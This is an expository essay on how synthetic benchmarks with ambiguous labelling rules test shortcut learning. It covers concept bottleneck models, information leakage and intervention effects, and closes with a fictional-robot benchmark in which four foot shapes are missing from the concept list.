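# Synthetic benchmarks with ambiguous labelling rules as tests of shortcut learning

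## What makes a labelling rule ambiguous, and how a test is built on it

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning model reaches right answers by a method that stops working when circumstances change. The models are mostly classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. A classifier learns from training examples, each an input paired with its correct answer, the label. Training adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels, but does not specify how to reach them, so the classifier can learn any rule that fits. Researchers then score the classifier on a benchmark, a fixed set of further examples. In a synthetic benchmark, a computer generates the examples. Some designers deliberately generate training data that fit more than one rule, to find out which rule a model learns.

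*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals have more cases than others. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails when an incidental regularity no longer holds. A cue is any property of the input that can be used to predict the label. The token is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in training but isn't part of the intended rule. A cloudy patch on the lung is also a cue, and is the one the doctors intended the classifier to use.

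A concept is a named property that a person can recognise in the input, such as "has pointed feet". *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) represents an input's concepts as a list of zeros and ones, c = (c₁, …, cₘ), where a one means the property is present. The labelling rule is the function from concepts to label that the designer uses to generate the dataset. The concept set is the list of concepts for which the model receives annotations, which may differ from those in the labelling rule.

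### The red circle

Suppose the training data contain two kinds of picture, red squares with the label A and blue circles with the label B. Colour predicts the label perfectly, and so does shape. The test shows a red circle. If the model has learned the colour rule it answers A, and if it has learned the shape rule it answers B. Two further rules fit the training data just as well:

| Rule | Red square (training) | Blue circle (training) | Red circle | Blue square |
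|---|---|---|---|---|
| A if red | A | B | A | B |
| A if square | A | B | B | A |
| A only if red and square | A | B | B | B |
| A if red or square | A | B | A | A |

All four rules have a training accuracy of 100%. An ordinary test does not separate them either. The test data is a random part of the original data, set aside before training, so it also contains only red squares and blue circles, and every rule scores 100% again. Adding more pictures from the same source would not change this.

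Geirhos and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort with stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location. Classifying by shape would also have worked, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which processes every part of a picture in the same way, could not have taken the location shortcut. The network's design, rather than the training data, determined which of the three rules it learned.

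A training set is ambiguous when two or more rules fit it equally well, and test inputs on which those rules disagree are called disambiguating examples. These examples are out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends finding out which cue a model uses by scoring the same answers against the labels each cue would give, one cue at a time. On fifty red circles and fifty blue squares, a model that follows colour scores 100% by the colour labels and 0% by the shape labels. A model that consistently follows either of the last two rules in the table scores 50% on both, as a guessing model would on average, so it helps to look at the individual answers.

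Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagine training pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to show whether the intended rule classifies animals or backgrounds. One label may not be enough when there are more than two candidate rules. In the table above, learning that a red circle is B eliminates the first and last rules but leaves two, and only the label of a blue square can decide between them.

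Long before the current interest in shortcuts, the information theorist Thomas Cover called cases like the red circle "ambiguous generalization". *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) restates his definition, under which a new point is ambiguous if the functions available to the learner can fit the training data together with that point under either label. Ambiguity therefore depends on the learner as well as the data. A model that receives only grey pictures, in which red and blue become the same grey, cannot tell a red circle from a blue one, so the red circle is not ambiguous for that model.

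### Three ways to build the ambiguity

The simplest construction, used in the red circle example, makes the cues agree on every training example. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) do this with colour, shape and size in what they call a diagonal dataset, then test on mixtures. A small blue triangle has three possible labels, each matching a different cue, so the network's answer shows which cue it followed. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same design to language. Networks learn to turn statements into questions from 100,000 training examples that fit two rules: move the main verb to the front, or move the first verb to the front. "The dog has slept" becomes "Has the dog slept?" under both. A sentence like "The dog that can bark has slept" separates them, because the second rule yields "Can the dog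 that bark has slept?" A further 10,000 test examples all separate the two rules in this way.

Designers can also leave a deciding concept off the list. Take all four coloured shapes, let the labelling rule be "A if square", and give the annotators a form with a box for colour and none for shape. A red square and a red circle now have identical entries and different labels, so no function of the recorded concepts can be right about both. This is an incomplete concept set. It matters most for a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts and then predicts the label from those predictions. A person can replace a wrongly predicted concept before the model computes the label, which is called an intervention, but nobody can correct a concept that has no entry. (Label information may still get through by routes other than the concepts' meaning, a problem known as leakage.)

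The omission can be hard to notice. Skirzyński and colleagues generate pictures of fictional robots with ten kinds of foot, five pointed and five flat. Whether the feet are pointed affects the label. The training pictures show only six of the ten kinds, so annotators who list the kinds they see will write down those six, which are enough for the training data. A robot with one of the other four kinds gets a "no" for every foot concept, whether its feet are pointed or flat.

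In the third construction, the designers give the model the labelling rule, and the rule maps several combinations of concepts to the same label. In an arithmetic task from *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024), the input is a pair of handwritten digits and the label is their sum. The model is given the rules of addition but is not told which digit each image shows. If a 2 and a 3 have the label 5, the label fits 4 and 1 or 0 and 5 equally well. A model that reads every 2 as a 4 and every 3 as a 1 still labels this pair correctly, but it labels a pair of 2s as 8 instead of 4. A wrong assignment of concepts that still produces the right label is called a reasoning shortcut, and measuring label accuracy on the training pairs will not detect it.

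### Wrong labels, unclear pictures and cues that mostly work

None of these constructions requires a mistake in the data, whereas label noise is a mismatch between the recorded label and the truth. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. The share can be much higher in collections of difficult images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) puts it at about 36% in ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

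Other pictures are unclear. One person may reasonably call an animal in a poor photograph a cat and another a dog, and *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training should preserve that spread of opinion instead of forcing a single answer. In natural photographs, wrong labels and unclear pictures can't always be told apart. For one photo collection, *Hard or Mislabeled?* cautions that when an annotator marks a label as wrong, the object may just be impossible to recognise. In the red-circle data, every label is correct and anyone can see what every picture shows, so neither relabelling nor sharper pictures would make the labelling rule less ambiguous.

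Datasets in which a spurious cue predicts the label most of the time are more similar to benchmarks with ambiguous labelling rules. In Waterbirds, a standard example, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, but a minority appear in front of the other background. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) grades datasets with known spurious cues by the strength of the cue. A cue is perfect if it appears in every example of one class and nowhere else, semi-perfect if it appears in only one class but not in all its examples, and soft if it can also appear in other classes. Of the 29 datasets in the survey's overview, 11 have perfect cues, 3 semi-perfect and 15 soft. Some of those with perfect cues are familiar image datasets to which a cue was added, such as a coloured patch that identifies the class.

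The effect of a shortcut's strength is easiest to see when designers can set it. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), each picture combines an object with a texture that matches the object's class with probability p. At p = 0.9, a model that follows texture alone is right on about 90% of the training pictures, while one that follows the object can be right on all of them, an advantage of about ten percentage points. At p = 1, that advantage disappears because the texture always matches the class.

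This changes what a bad result means. A model that follows texture at p = 0.9 has ignored evidence against that cue, whereas at p = 1 there is no such evidence. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that deep networks can prefer a less predictive cue that is easy to pick up over a more predictive one that is harder to pick up. Many remedies give extra weight to exceptions, such as landbirds on water, so they have nothing to work with when the cue is perfect. The survey notes that Group DRO, a standard method of this type, can never correct a model when the planted cue is present in every sample.

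### Why the data are synthetic

In real data, usually nobody can write down the true rule, such as a formula for "cow". Skirzyński and colleagues looked at the ten datasets that researchers use most for concept bottleneck models and found noisy, missing or subjective concept annotations in every one. When a model fails on such data, the model or the annotations may be at fault, and it is impossible to know which from the score alone. Better annotation is also expensive, since a task with m concepts costs m times as much to annotate.

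A generator removes these difficulties. The designers pick the concepts, compute the label and then draw the picture, so they know the right answer and the reason for it. They can hold out one kind of foot, blur the image or change the labelling rule while keeping everything else the same, so if accuracy falls, they know the cause. However, the tasks are less realistic. Skirzyński and colleagues say that their simplified tasks may overestimate performance on real data, and they offer the benchmarks for diagnosing models, not ranking them. They expect a finding to carry over to real tasks that share the mechanism behind it, which is plausible but has to be shown for each mechanism.

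### Is the failure real?

An obvious objection to these tests is that the model fails because the designers withheld the answer. Geirhos and colleagues concede that a network could not infer the difference between the intended rule and the shortcut from their training pictures. Someone who learned category A from red squares and category B from blue circles, and then called a red circle A, would not have made a mistake in any ordinary sense. The test directly measures which rule a model adopts when the training data fit both, and adopting the shortcut counts as a failure only once someone specifies which rule was wanted.

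Which labelling rule people want depends on the task. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that shape is the right feature to rely on for birds, whereas for traffic signs it can make sense to put colour first. They use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information a dataset provides and what the task requires. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, treat "spurious" as a judgement relative to the developer's intentions. They found researchers objecting to correlations on four grounds: that they are irrelevant to the task, that they fail on new data, that no human would use them, or that they do harm. A non-causal correlation can still be useful. For example, tides do not cause moonlight, but both follow the phase of the moon, so one is a fair guide to the other.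 Similarly, relying on colour instead of shape causes no problems if the two always agree in use.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++, although both benchmarks are meant to measure resistance to spurious cues. If results differ this much between datasets that contain exceptions to the spurious cue, a result from a synthetic dataset where two rules fit every label needs separate support before anyone applies it elsewhere.

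But ties do occur outside the laboratory. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues retrained production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records with arbitrary changes, such as a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). The retrained versions scored about the same on ordinary held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests, which probe conditions that matter in practice. Nobody had planted a cue. The ordinary data didn't determine how the systems should behave under those other conditions, so their behaviour there depended on chance.

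That is good evidence that underspecification is common, but it does not show that a tie between rules built into a particular benchmark resembles one that a deployed system will meet. To judge that, we need to know whether the model had any information that could have decided between the rules, and whether anyone has found the same failure in data that was not constructed to create the tie.

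## Hiding concepts from a model that must predict through them

A concept missing from the annotators' list can still be visible in the picture. If it is, a model that fails had the information it needed; otherwise, the designers withheld that information. The difference matters a great deal for concept bottleneck models, because their labels should depend only on the listed concepts.

### Training and correcting the model

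In a concept bottleneck model, a concept encoder takes the input, say a photograph of a bird, and gives each listed concept a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.92 for "black wings" and 0.08 for "hooked beak". A label predictor receives only these scores and names the species. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts:

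- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the annotated concepts from the input, while the label predictor learns to predict the label from the annotations themselves.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's scores, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising λ × (concept error) + (label error), where λ sets how much the concepts count. At λ = 0 nothing ties the scores to their names, and the model is an ordinary classifier.

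If the bird does have a hooked beak, a user can intervene by replacing 0.08 with 1. To test whether interventions help, researchers simulate them by replacing predicted concepts with the annotated ones, a few at a time, and measuring the label error after each step. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs et al., 2024) defines a model's "intervenability" as its average label error before the intervention minus the error afterwards, so a positive value means corrections help.

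### A worked example

Let the label be 1 if c₁ or c₂ (or both) is present, and 0 otherwise. Each concept is present in half the examples, independently of the other, and the concept set contains only c₁. When c₁ is present, the label is always 1. When c₁ is absent, the label depends on c₂, which the model can't see, so any prediction is right half the time. The best possible accuracy from c₁ alone is therefore ½ + ½ × ½ = 75%.

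We can add a spurious cue, a coloured border around the picture that agrees with c₂ in 90% of training examples. A model that uses the border in place of c₂ is right in ½ + ½ × 0.9 = 95% of training examples. If the border is random at test time, the model's accuracy falls to 75%. If the border agrees with c₂ only 10% of the time, accuracy falls to ½ + ½ × 0.1 = 55%, which is worse than ignoring the border.

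| Rule the model follows | Border agrees 90% (training) | Border random | Border agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if c₁ | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 if c₁ or border | 95% | 75% | 55% |
| 1 if c₁ or c₂ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the input does not show c₂, the second row is the best any model can do on the training data. The fall to 55% in that row then does not show a preference for borders over concepts, because the model had no alternative to borders.

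If the input does show c₂, the model could have reached 100% accuracy. The training data also contained evidence against the border rule, which gives the wrong label in 5% of examples. A model that follows the border anyway has taken a shortcut when a better rule was available.

Published definitions of incompleteness differ on this point. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call a concept set incomplete if H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that the listed concepts C leave some uncertainty about the label Y. In the example, half a bit remains whether or not c₂ is visible. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, instead judges completeness by whether I(Y; X | C), the information that the input X adds about the label once the concepts are known, is close to zero. In the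 example, it is half a bit if c₂ is visible, 0.27 bits if only the border is, and zero if neither is. Only the second definition depends on whether the model could have done better.

A model whose label predictor receives only a 0 or 1 for c₁ stays in the first row of the table. The border can't mislead the model, but the model also can't use c₂, however clearly the picture shows c₂.

### A generator with 90 hidden concepts

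Laguna and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which the missing concepts can be recovered from the input. It consists of tables of numbers, not pictures, and has two settings. The "bottleneck" setting works as follows:

1. Draw 50,000 rows of 1,500 numbers from a multivariate normal distribution with random means and covariances. Each row is one input.
2. Pass each row through a neural network with random weights, which turns it into 30 numbers.
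3. Set each concept to 1 if its number is at or above the median for the dataset, and to 0 otherwise. Each concept is then present in about half the rows.
4. Pass the 30 concepts through a second random network that outputs a single number, and cut this at its median to get the label.

In the "incomplete" setting, the first network produces 120 concepts and the label depends on all of them, but the model receives annotations for only 30, leaving the other 90 latent. The generator computes all 120 from the same 1,500 numbers and adds no noise, so the input determines the label exactly. This is the visible case of the worked example. Learning two random networks from limited data is still hard, and even in the bottleneck setting, the models scored only about 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of positive above negative examples.

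With the incomplete set, an ordinary network trained without concepts predicted the label better than a concept bottleneck model. Laguna and colleagues also tested "post hoc" bottleneck models, which add a concept layer to an already trained network. Replacing these models' predicted concepts with true ones worsened their label predictions. The generator contains no planted cue, so the results show that hiding concepts can hurt prediction, but not that any model took a shortcut.

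The pattern also appeared in two collections of chest X-rays, which had not been constructed to produce it. The concepts were 13 findings such as fracture and pneumonia, and interventions on the post hoc models helped slightly, did nothing or did harm. Laguna and colleagues suspect leakage in the synthetic case. The X-ray results may have the same cause, but the similarity doesn't establish this because nobody knows which concepts are missing from the X-ray data.

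### Incomplete lists that still help

Some incomplete concept lists are much more useful than others. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) calls a list "performant" if a bottleneck model trained on it clearly beats random guessing, and "nonperformant" if it does not. The paper's example of a performant list uses CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which form 20 groups of five. If the groups are the only concepts, knowing a photograph's group leaves five possible classes, so a guess is right 20% of the time instead of 1%.

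Their bottleneck model reached 11% accuracy with its own group predictions and the expected 20% with the true groups. They then added a residual channel, which passes extra numbers with no assigned meaning from the input to the label predictor. Accuracy rose to 60%, and to 72% with the true groups, so the concepts were still useful alongside the channel.

Accuracy can be a misleading test of whether a concept is useful. In the worked example, a model that always answers 1 is right 75% of the time. Knowing only c₁ or only the border does not improve on that, but knowing both raises accuracy to 95%.

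Zabounidis and colleagues' example of a nonperformant list is also less clear than the term suggests. It comes from CUB, the standard bird dataset in this field, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Annotators often disagree about the attributes of individual birds, so researchers usually give every photograph of a species the attributes that most of its photographs have. Without this majority vote, the bottleneck model reached 47% accuracy, far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so the list did carry information about the species. Supplying the annotated concepts lowered accuracy to 37% because the annotations were too noisy to serve as corrections.

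### How information leaks

Leakage is label information that concept scores or an extra channel carry beyond what the concepts mean. It can occur even when every concept prediction is correct. In the worked example, suppose the encoder gives c₁ a score of 0.9 when it is present. When c₁ is absent, the encoder gives 0.4 if the picture has a border and 0.1 if not. All these scores are correct when rounded to 0 or 1. But a label predictor that answers 1 whenever the score exceeds 0.25 is using the border, and it reaches 95% accuracy.

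Suppose a user sets c₁ to its true value. A score of 0.4 becomes 0, which erases the information about the border, and accuracy drops from 95% to 75% even though the user entered only correct values. If the border agrees with c₂ only 10% of the time, the same intervention raises accuracy from 55% to 75%. Whether an intervention helps therefore depends on whether the leaked information still predicts c₂ correctly.

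Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares how much the predicted concept ĉᵢ and the true concept cᵢ each reveal about the label y:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes a similar comparison for pairs of concepts, to detect cases where, for example, the score for "black wings" also carries information about the beak.

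In the example, H(y) is 0.81 bits and the true c₁ provides 0.31 of them. The score that also encodes the border provides 0.58, so CTL is about 0.33. If the score encoded c₂ instead of the border, CTL would be about 0.62. The model that follows the intended rule would have the higher leakage, because CTL measures how much extra information the score carries, not whether that information is spurious.

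In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) use a different quantity, I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the predicted concepts add about the label once the true concepts are known. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts, then compare their errors. On synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage, the estimates generally changed in the expected direction. Some were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single value.

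Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal any leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic pictures of coloured three-dimensional shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, the first model's label accuracy stayed the same and the second's fell by 67 percentage points. The second model's label predictor depended on small differences between concept scores that all rounded to the right answer.

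A leakage score near zero does not prove that a model uses its concepts either. In the robot benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues found that one design had almost no leakage because it bypasses the concepts and predicts the label from the image.

### One score, several causes

To see what causes leakage, Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets, three of them synthetic, and trained models at three values of λ. Leakage was higher with the incomplete set in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Label accuracy dropped at high λ but stayed roughly the same as with the full set at low λ, because leaked information made up for the missing concepts.

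They then kept every concept but made the label predictor too simple for the task. A linear predictor adds up weighted concepts, so it cannot represent a rule such as "exactly one of two concepts is present". When the labelling rule included interactions like this, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons. The encoder can compute the interaction and pass the result to the predictor through the concept scores.

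Both problems lower label accuracy and raise both leakage scores. Parisini and colleagues call them "degenerate" because these symptoms do not distinguish them. Leakage also increases when concept supervision is weak (a low λ) or when concept scores can hold more detail than a yes or no, so a high leakage score does not show that the concept set is incomplete.

One recommended diagnostic is to train several label predictors directly on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If a more flexible predictor does much better, the linear one was too simple. If even very flexible predictors fail, the concepts probably don't contain enough information to predict the label. Designers of synthetic data already know which explanation is correct, so they can check whether this kind of diagnosis works.

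### Should designers try to prevent leakage?

Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage makes a model unsafe for important decisions. They imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in the score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes this hidden information, and the recommendation may shift for reasons unrelated to the correction. They also note that removing up to 90% of the annotated concepts in CUB left accuracy essentially unchanged for concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. Much of that accuracy must therefore come from something other than the annotated concepts.

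Espinosa Zarlenga replies that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. On this view, leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the extra part of the representation to hold all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the listed concepts. Localisation requires the information about each listed concept to be in the part that an intervention changes. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for label errors made when all the listed concepts have their true values.

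The main experiments use two versions of CUB. The complete version has 112 concepts in 28 groups, such as wing colour and size, and every species has a unique concept profile, so the concepts determine the label. The incomplete version keeps seven randomly chosen groups, with 22 concepts. On this version, an independently trained bottleneck model with almost no leakage reached 47.6%. A model with 500 extra unlabelled numbers and the new penalty reached 73.3%, predicted the concepts about equally well, and improved further with interventions.

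Some leaky models trained without the penalty gained nothing from interventions on the incomplete version. On the complete version all of them gained, though some only a little. Only the concept list changed, so this is good evidence that leakage alone does not ruin interventions and that missing concepts are a large part of the problem.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared each label predictor's five largest input weights for each species. The leaky model and the model with almost no leakage shared 4.3 of the five on average, nearly the same as two low-leakage models trained from different random seeds (4.5). This suggests that the leaky model and the model with almost no leakage used the listed concepts similarly. The comparison is weaker evidence about the extra channel, since 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones.

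Espinosa Zarlenga had noted that interventions also depend on how the label predictor uses its inputs. In October 2026, Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proved that the two conditions do not make interventions safe. A correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, and the label predictor is optimal for its training inputs. The harm arises because an intervention changes the concept but not the extra channel. Suppose the encoder always misses a heron's long beak, and the extra channel also carries a sign of herons. The label predictor learns that "no long beak" together with this sign means heron. Correcting the beak produces a combination that never occurred in training, so the label predictor could output any label.

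Verghese and colleagues then tested partial corrections, since few users would check every concept. They drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average label error, but in 91.2% of the orders the error rose at some point above its level with no corrections. This count includes any increase, and most were small. A second penalty, for any single correction that increases the error, cut the share to 51.4% and the average worst increase by about 93%, with almost no change in accuracy. Corrections did more harm when the concept set explained less of the label, both on CUB and on synthetic data where the researchers controlled how much the hidden concepts mattered.

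*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) changes the design so that the extra channel responds to corrections. The model learns how the concepts and the extra numbers vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the model shifts the extra numbers to the values predicted from the correction. The paper reports that, on incomplete versions of CUB and of a dataset of animal photographs, the model is more accurate than competing designs and corrections still work.

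None of this shows what the extra channel contains. The rise from 47.6% to 73.3% on CUB could come from the 90 attributes missing from the list, from the background behind the bird, or from both, and testing on photographs from the same collection cannot distinguish between these explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern and cites earlier work in which leakage could badly disrupt interventions when the data changed. But he treats shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general and sets them aside.

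That omission matters in the worked example. If c₂ is hidden, an extra channel that encodes the border satisfies sufficiency exactly, because the border is the only information the input adds to c₁. Intervening on c₁ does not change this channel, so accuracy stays at 95% however many corrections a user makes. When the border agrees with c₂ only 10% of the time, accuracy falls to 55%, and correcting the listed concepts cannot raise it.

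## The robot benchmark, where the concept list misses four foot shapes

Nobody knows the full labelling rule for bird photographs, so it is hard to find out what a model uses in place of a missing concept. Skirzyński and colleagues wrote the rule for their fictional robots, so they know which concept is missing, how much it matters and which robots it affects.

The robots come from a psychology experiment. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) showed 150 people eight alien robots, four "glorps" and four "drents", and then asked them to sort new ones. Body shape was a fair guide, since three of the four glorps were square and three of the four drents were round. The feet were a perfect guide, since all the glorps' feet were pointed and all the drents' feet were flat, but this rule was harder to spot because each robot's feet had a different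 shape. Of the 75 participants who had to explain why each robot might belong to its type, 26 reported the foot rule. The other 75 had to describe each robot. They mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, but only 6 reported the rule. Describers tended to name particular features, such as triangular feet, while explainers used more general terms.

Skirzyński and colleagues test what happens when the training data's annotators, like the describers, name each kind of foot without noticing what the kinds have in common.

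### How a robot gets its label

Each robot has nine body parts, and each part has two main forms:

- a square or round head
- a square or round body
- knees or no knees
- elbows or no elbows
- antennae or no antennae
- square or triangular ears
- an open or closed mouth
- round or angular hands
- flat or pointed feet

Hands also come in six varieties and feet in ten, which gives 2⁷ × 6 × 10 = 7,680 different robots. With 120 colour schemes, the generator can draw 921,600 pictures. The colours carry no information about the label.

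In the main version of the benchmark, the label (Glorp or Drent) depends on a score:

score = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointed feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5

Each feature counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if not. The generator labels the robot a Glorp with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−4.2 × score)). A score of 0.5 makes Glorp 89% likely, and a score of 1.5 makes it more than 99% likely. Negative scores of the same size make Drent equally likely. Only 8% of robots score 0.5 or −0.5, and the rest score further from zero, so a model that detected every feature would be right 99% of the time.

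A robot with a closed mouth and a round body but none of the other features scores 12 − 16.5 = −4.5 with flat feet, which makes it almost certainly a Drent, and 3.5 with pointed feet, which makes it almost certainly a Glorp. Foot shape determines whether the score is positive or negative in 60 of the 128 combinations of the other features, or 47%.

Researchers can change several other settings:

- **Prevalence.** Under a second labelling rule, a robot is a Drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees, so Drents make up one robot in eight.
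- **Visibility.** PyPI's *Concept Benchmark*, the download page for the generator, lists picture sizes of 8, 32 and 600 pixels. The main experiments use 32 pixels, at which the models' knee detectors do no better than guessing.
- **Annotation.** The generator can delete concept labels at random, or delete them three times as often when the concept is present as when it is absent.
- **Modality.** The same robot can appear as a picture, a written description or a row in a table. Some descriptions say only that the robot "has feet", which hides the deciding property.

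### A list that fits the training pictures

The training sample has 3,800 robots with six kinds of feet, three pointed and three flat. Two kinds each make up 30% of the sample, and the other four each make up 10%. The 10,000 test robots are split equally among all ten kinds, so 40% of them have feet that never appeared in training.

The "oracle" concept set contains seven true concepts, including whether the feet are pointed. The "discovered" set replaces that concept with the six kinds of feet that annotators would find in the training sample, for a total of twelve concepts. Both sets leave out hands and elbows, though only elbows affect the label.

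The training pictures fit equally well with a rule that pointed feet count towards Glorp and a rule that only three specific kinds of feet do. Robots with the four unseen kinds show which rule a model has learned. The oracle annotations favour the first rule because they group the kinds as pointed or flat, whereas the discovered annotations label each kind separately without grouping them.

The table compares an ordinary network trained without concepts, the plain concept bottleneck model (CBM), and three extensions of the CBM. The extensions, CEM, ProbCBM and ECBM, can all use information from the picture beyond the listed concepts. For the "corrected" columns, the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value for each robot where a correction had more than a 20% chance of changing the predicted label. The accuracies are averages over ten random seeds.

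| Model | Oracle, uncorrected | Oracle, corrected | Discovered, uncorrected | Discovered, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary network | 88% | – | 88% | – |

Corrections raise the CBM about four points above the ordinary network when it uses the oracle concepts, but with the discovered concepts it stays about two points below the network even after every correction. Most of the shortfall comes from robots with unfamiliar feet. With the discovered concepts, the corrected CBM labels 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the rest. With the oracle concepts, it labels 91% of the same robots correctly, so they are not much harder in other respects.

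Corrections fail on these robots because the correct answer for all six foot concepts is "no", whether the feet are pointed or flat. A user who checks all twelve concepts only confirms these answers.

Because the rule is known, we can calculate how well any model could have done with this information. Two of the four unseen kinds are pointed and two are flat, so for a robot with a closed mouth and a round body, any answer is right only half the time. If all combinations of parts are equally common, the best possible accuracy on robots with unseen feet is about 77%, which is what the CBM achieved. The same calculation gives 93% for the oracle concepts, which lack only one deciding concept, elbows.

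Like the model that could use only a coloured border, the CBM had no better rule available, so its 77% does not show a preference for shortcuts.

The ordinary network received the whole picture, so it could use features outside the discovered concepts. A model limited to those concepts could reach at most about 87% on the full test. The network scored slightly higher, at 88%, which suggests that it used the unfamiliar feet to some extent. Its score is still well below the 99% possible with every feature, partly because knees and elbows are hard to detect at 32 pixels.

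### Why the other designs do not recover the foot shape

All three extended designs could in principle use the shape of an unfamiliar foot. But none outperforms the ordinary network when using the discovered concepts, even after perfect corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues traced each failure to a different cause.

CEM is a concept embedding model. To find out whether its embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for concepts) contained the missing foot shape, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that predict one property from a model's internal numbers. They trained one probe on robots with unseen feet and tested it on other robots with unseen feet. They trained a second probe on the original training robots and tested it on robots with unseen feet. They did this for four CEMs that differed only in their random seed:

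| CEM | Probe trained on unseen feet | Probe trained on familiar feet | Label accuracy, familiar feet | Label accuracy, unseen feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 83.1% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 57.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 29.6% | 89.9% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 47.5% | 91.1% | 71.2% |

The first probe almost always distinguished pointed feet from flat ones, so the embeddings contained the shape. The second probe did well in only one of the four models, and in the third model it was wrong more often than right. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that CEM encodes the missing concept in a form that a model trained on familiar feet cannot use.

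The first probe learned from robots with unseen feet, using true foot shapes that the researchers supplied. CEM never had these examples, so the probe's success does not mean that CEM failed to use information it had. It shows that pointed and flat unfamiliar feet produce different numbers, but the training data did not establish which numbers meant "pointed".

The four models, trained from different seeds, are almost equally accurate on familiar feet, but on unseen feet their accuracy varies by 12 percentage points. The training data don't determine how a model treats unfamiliar feet, so the result depends on the seed, as it did in the systems that D'Amour and colleagues retrained. The first model, whose embeddings carried over best, exceeded the 77% limit for models that use only the listed concepts, so it was possible to use the missing shape. Four models are too few to estimate how often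 this happens.

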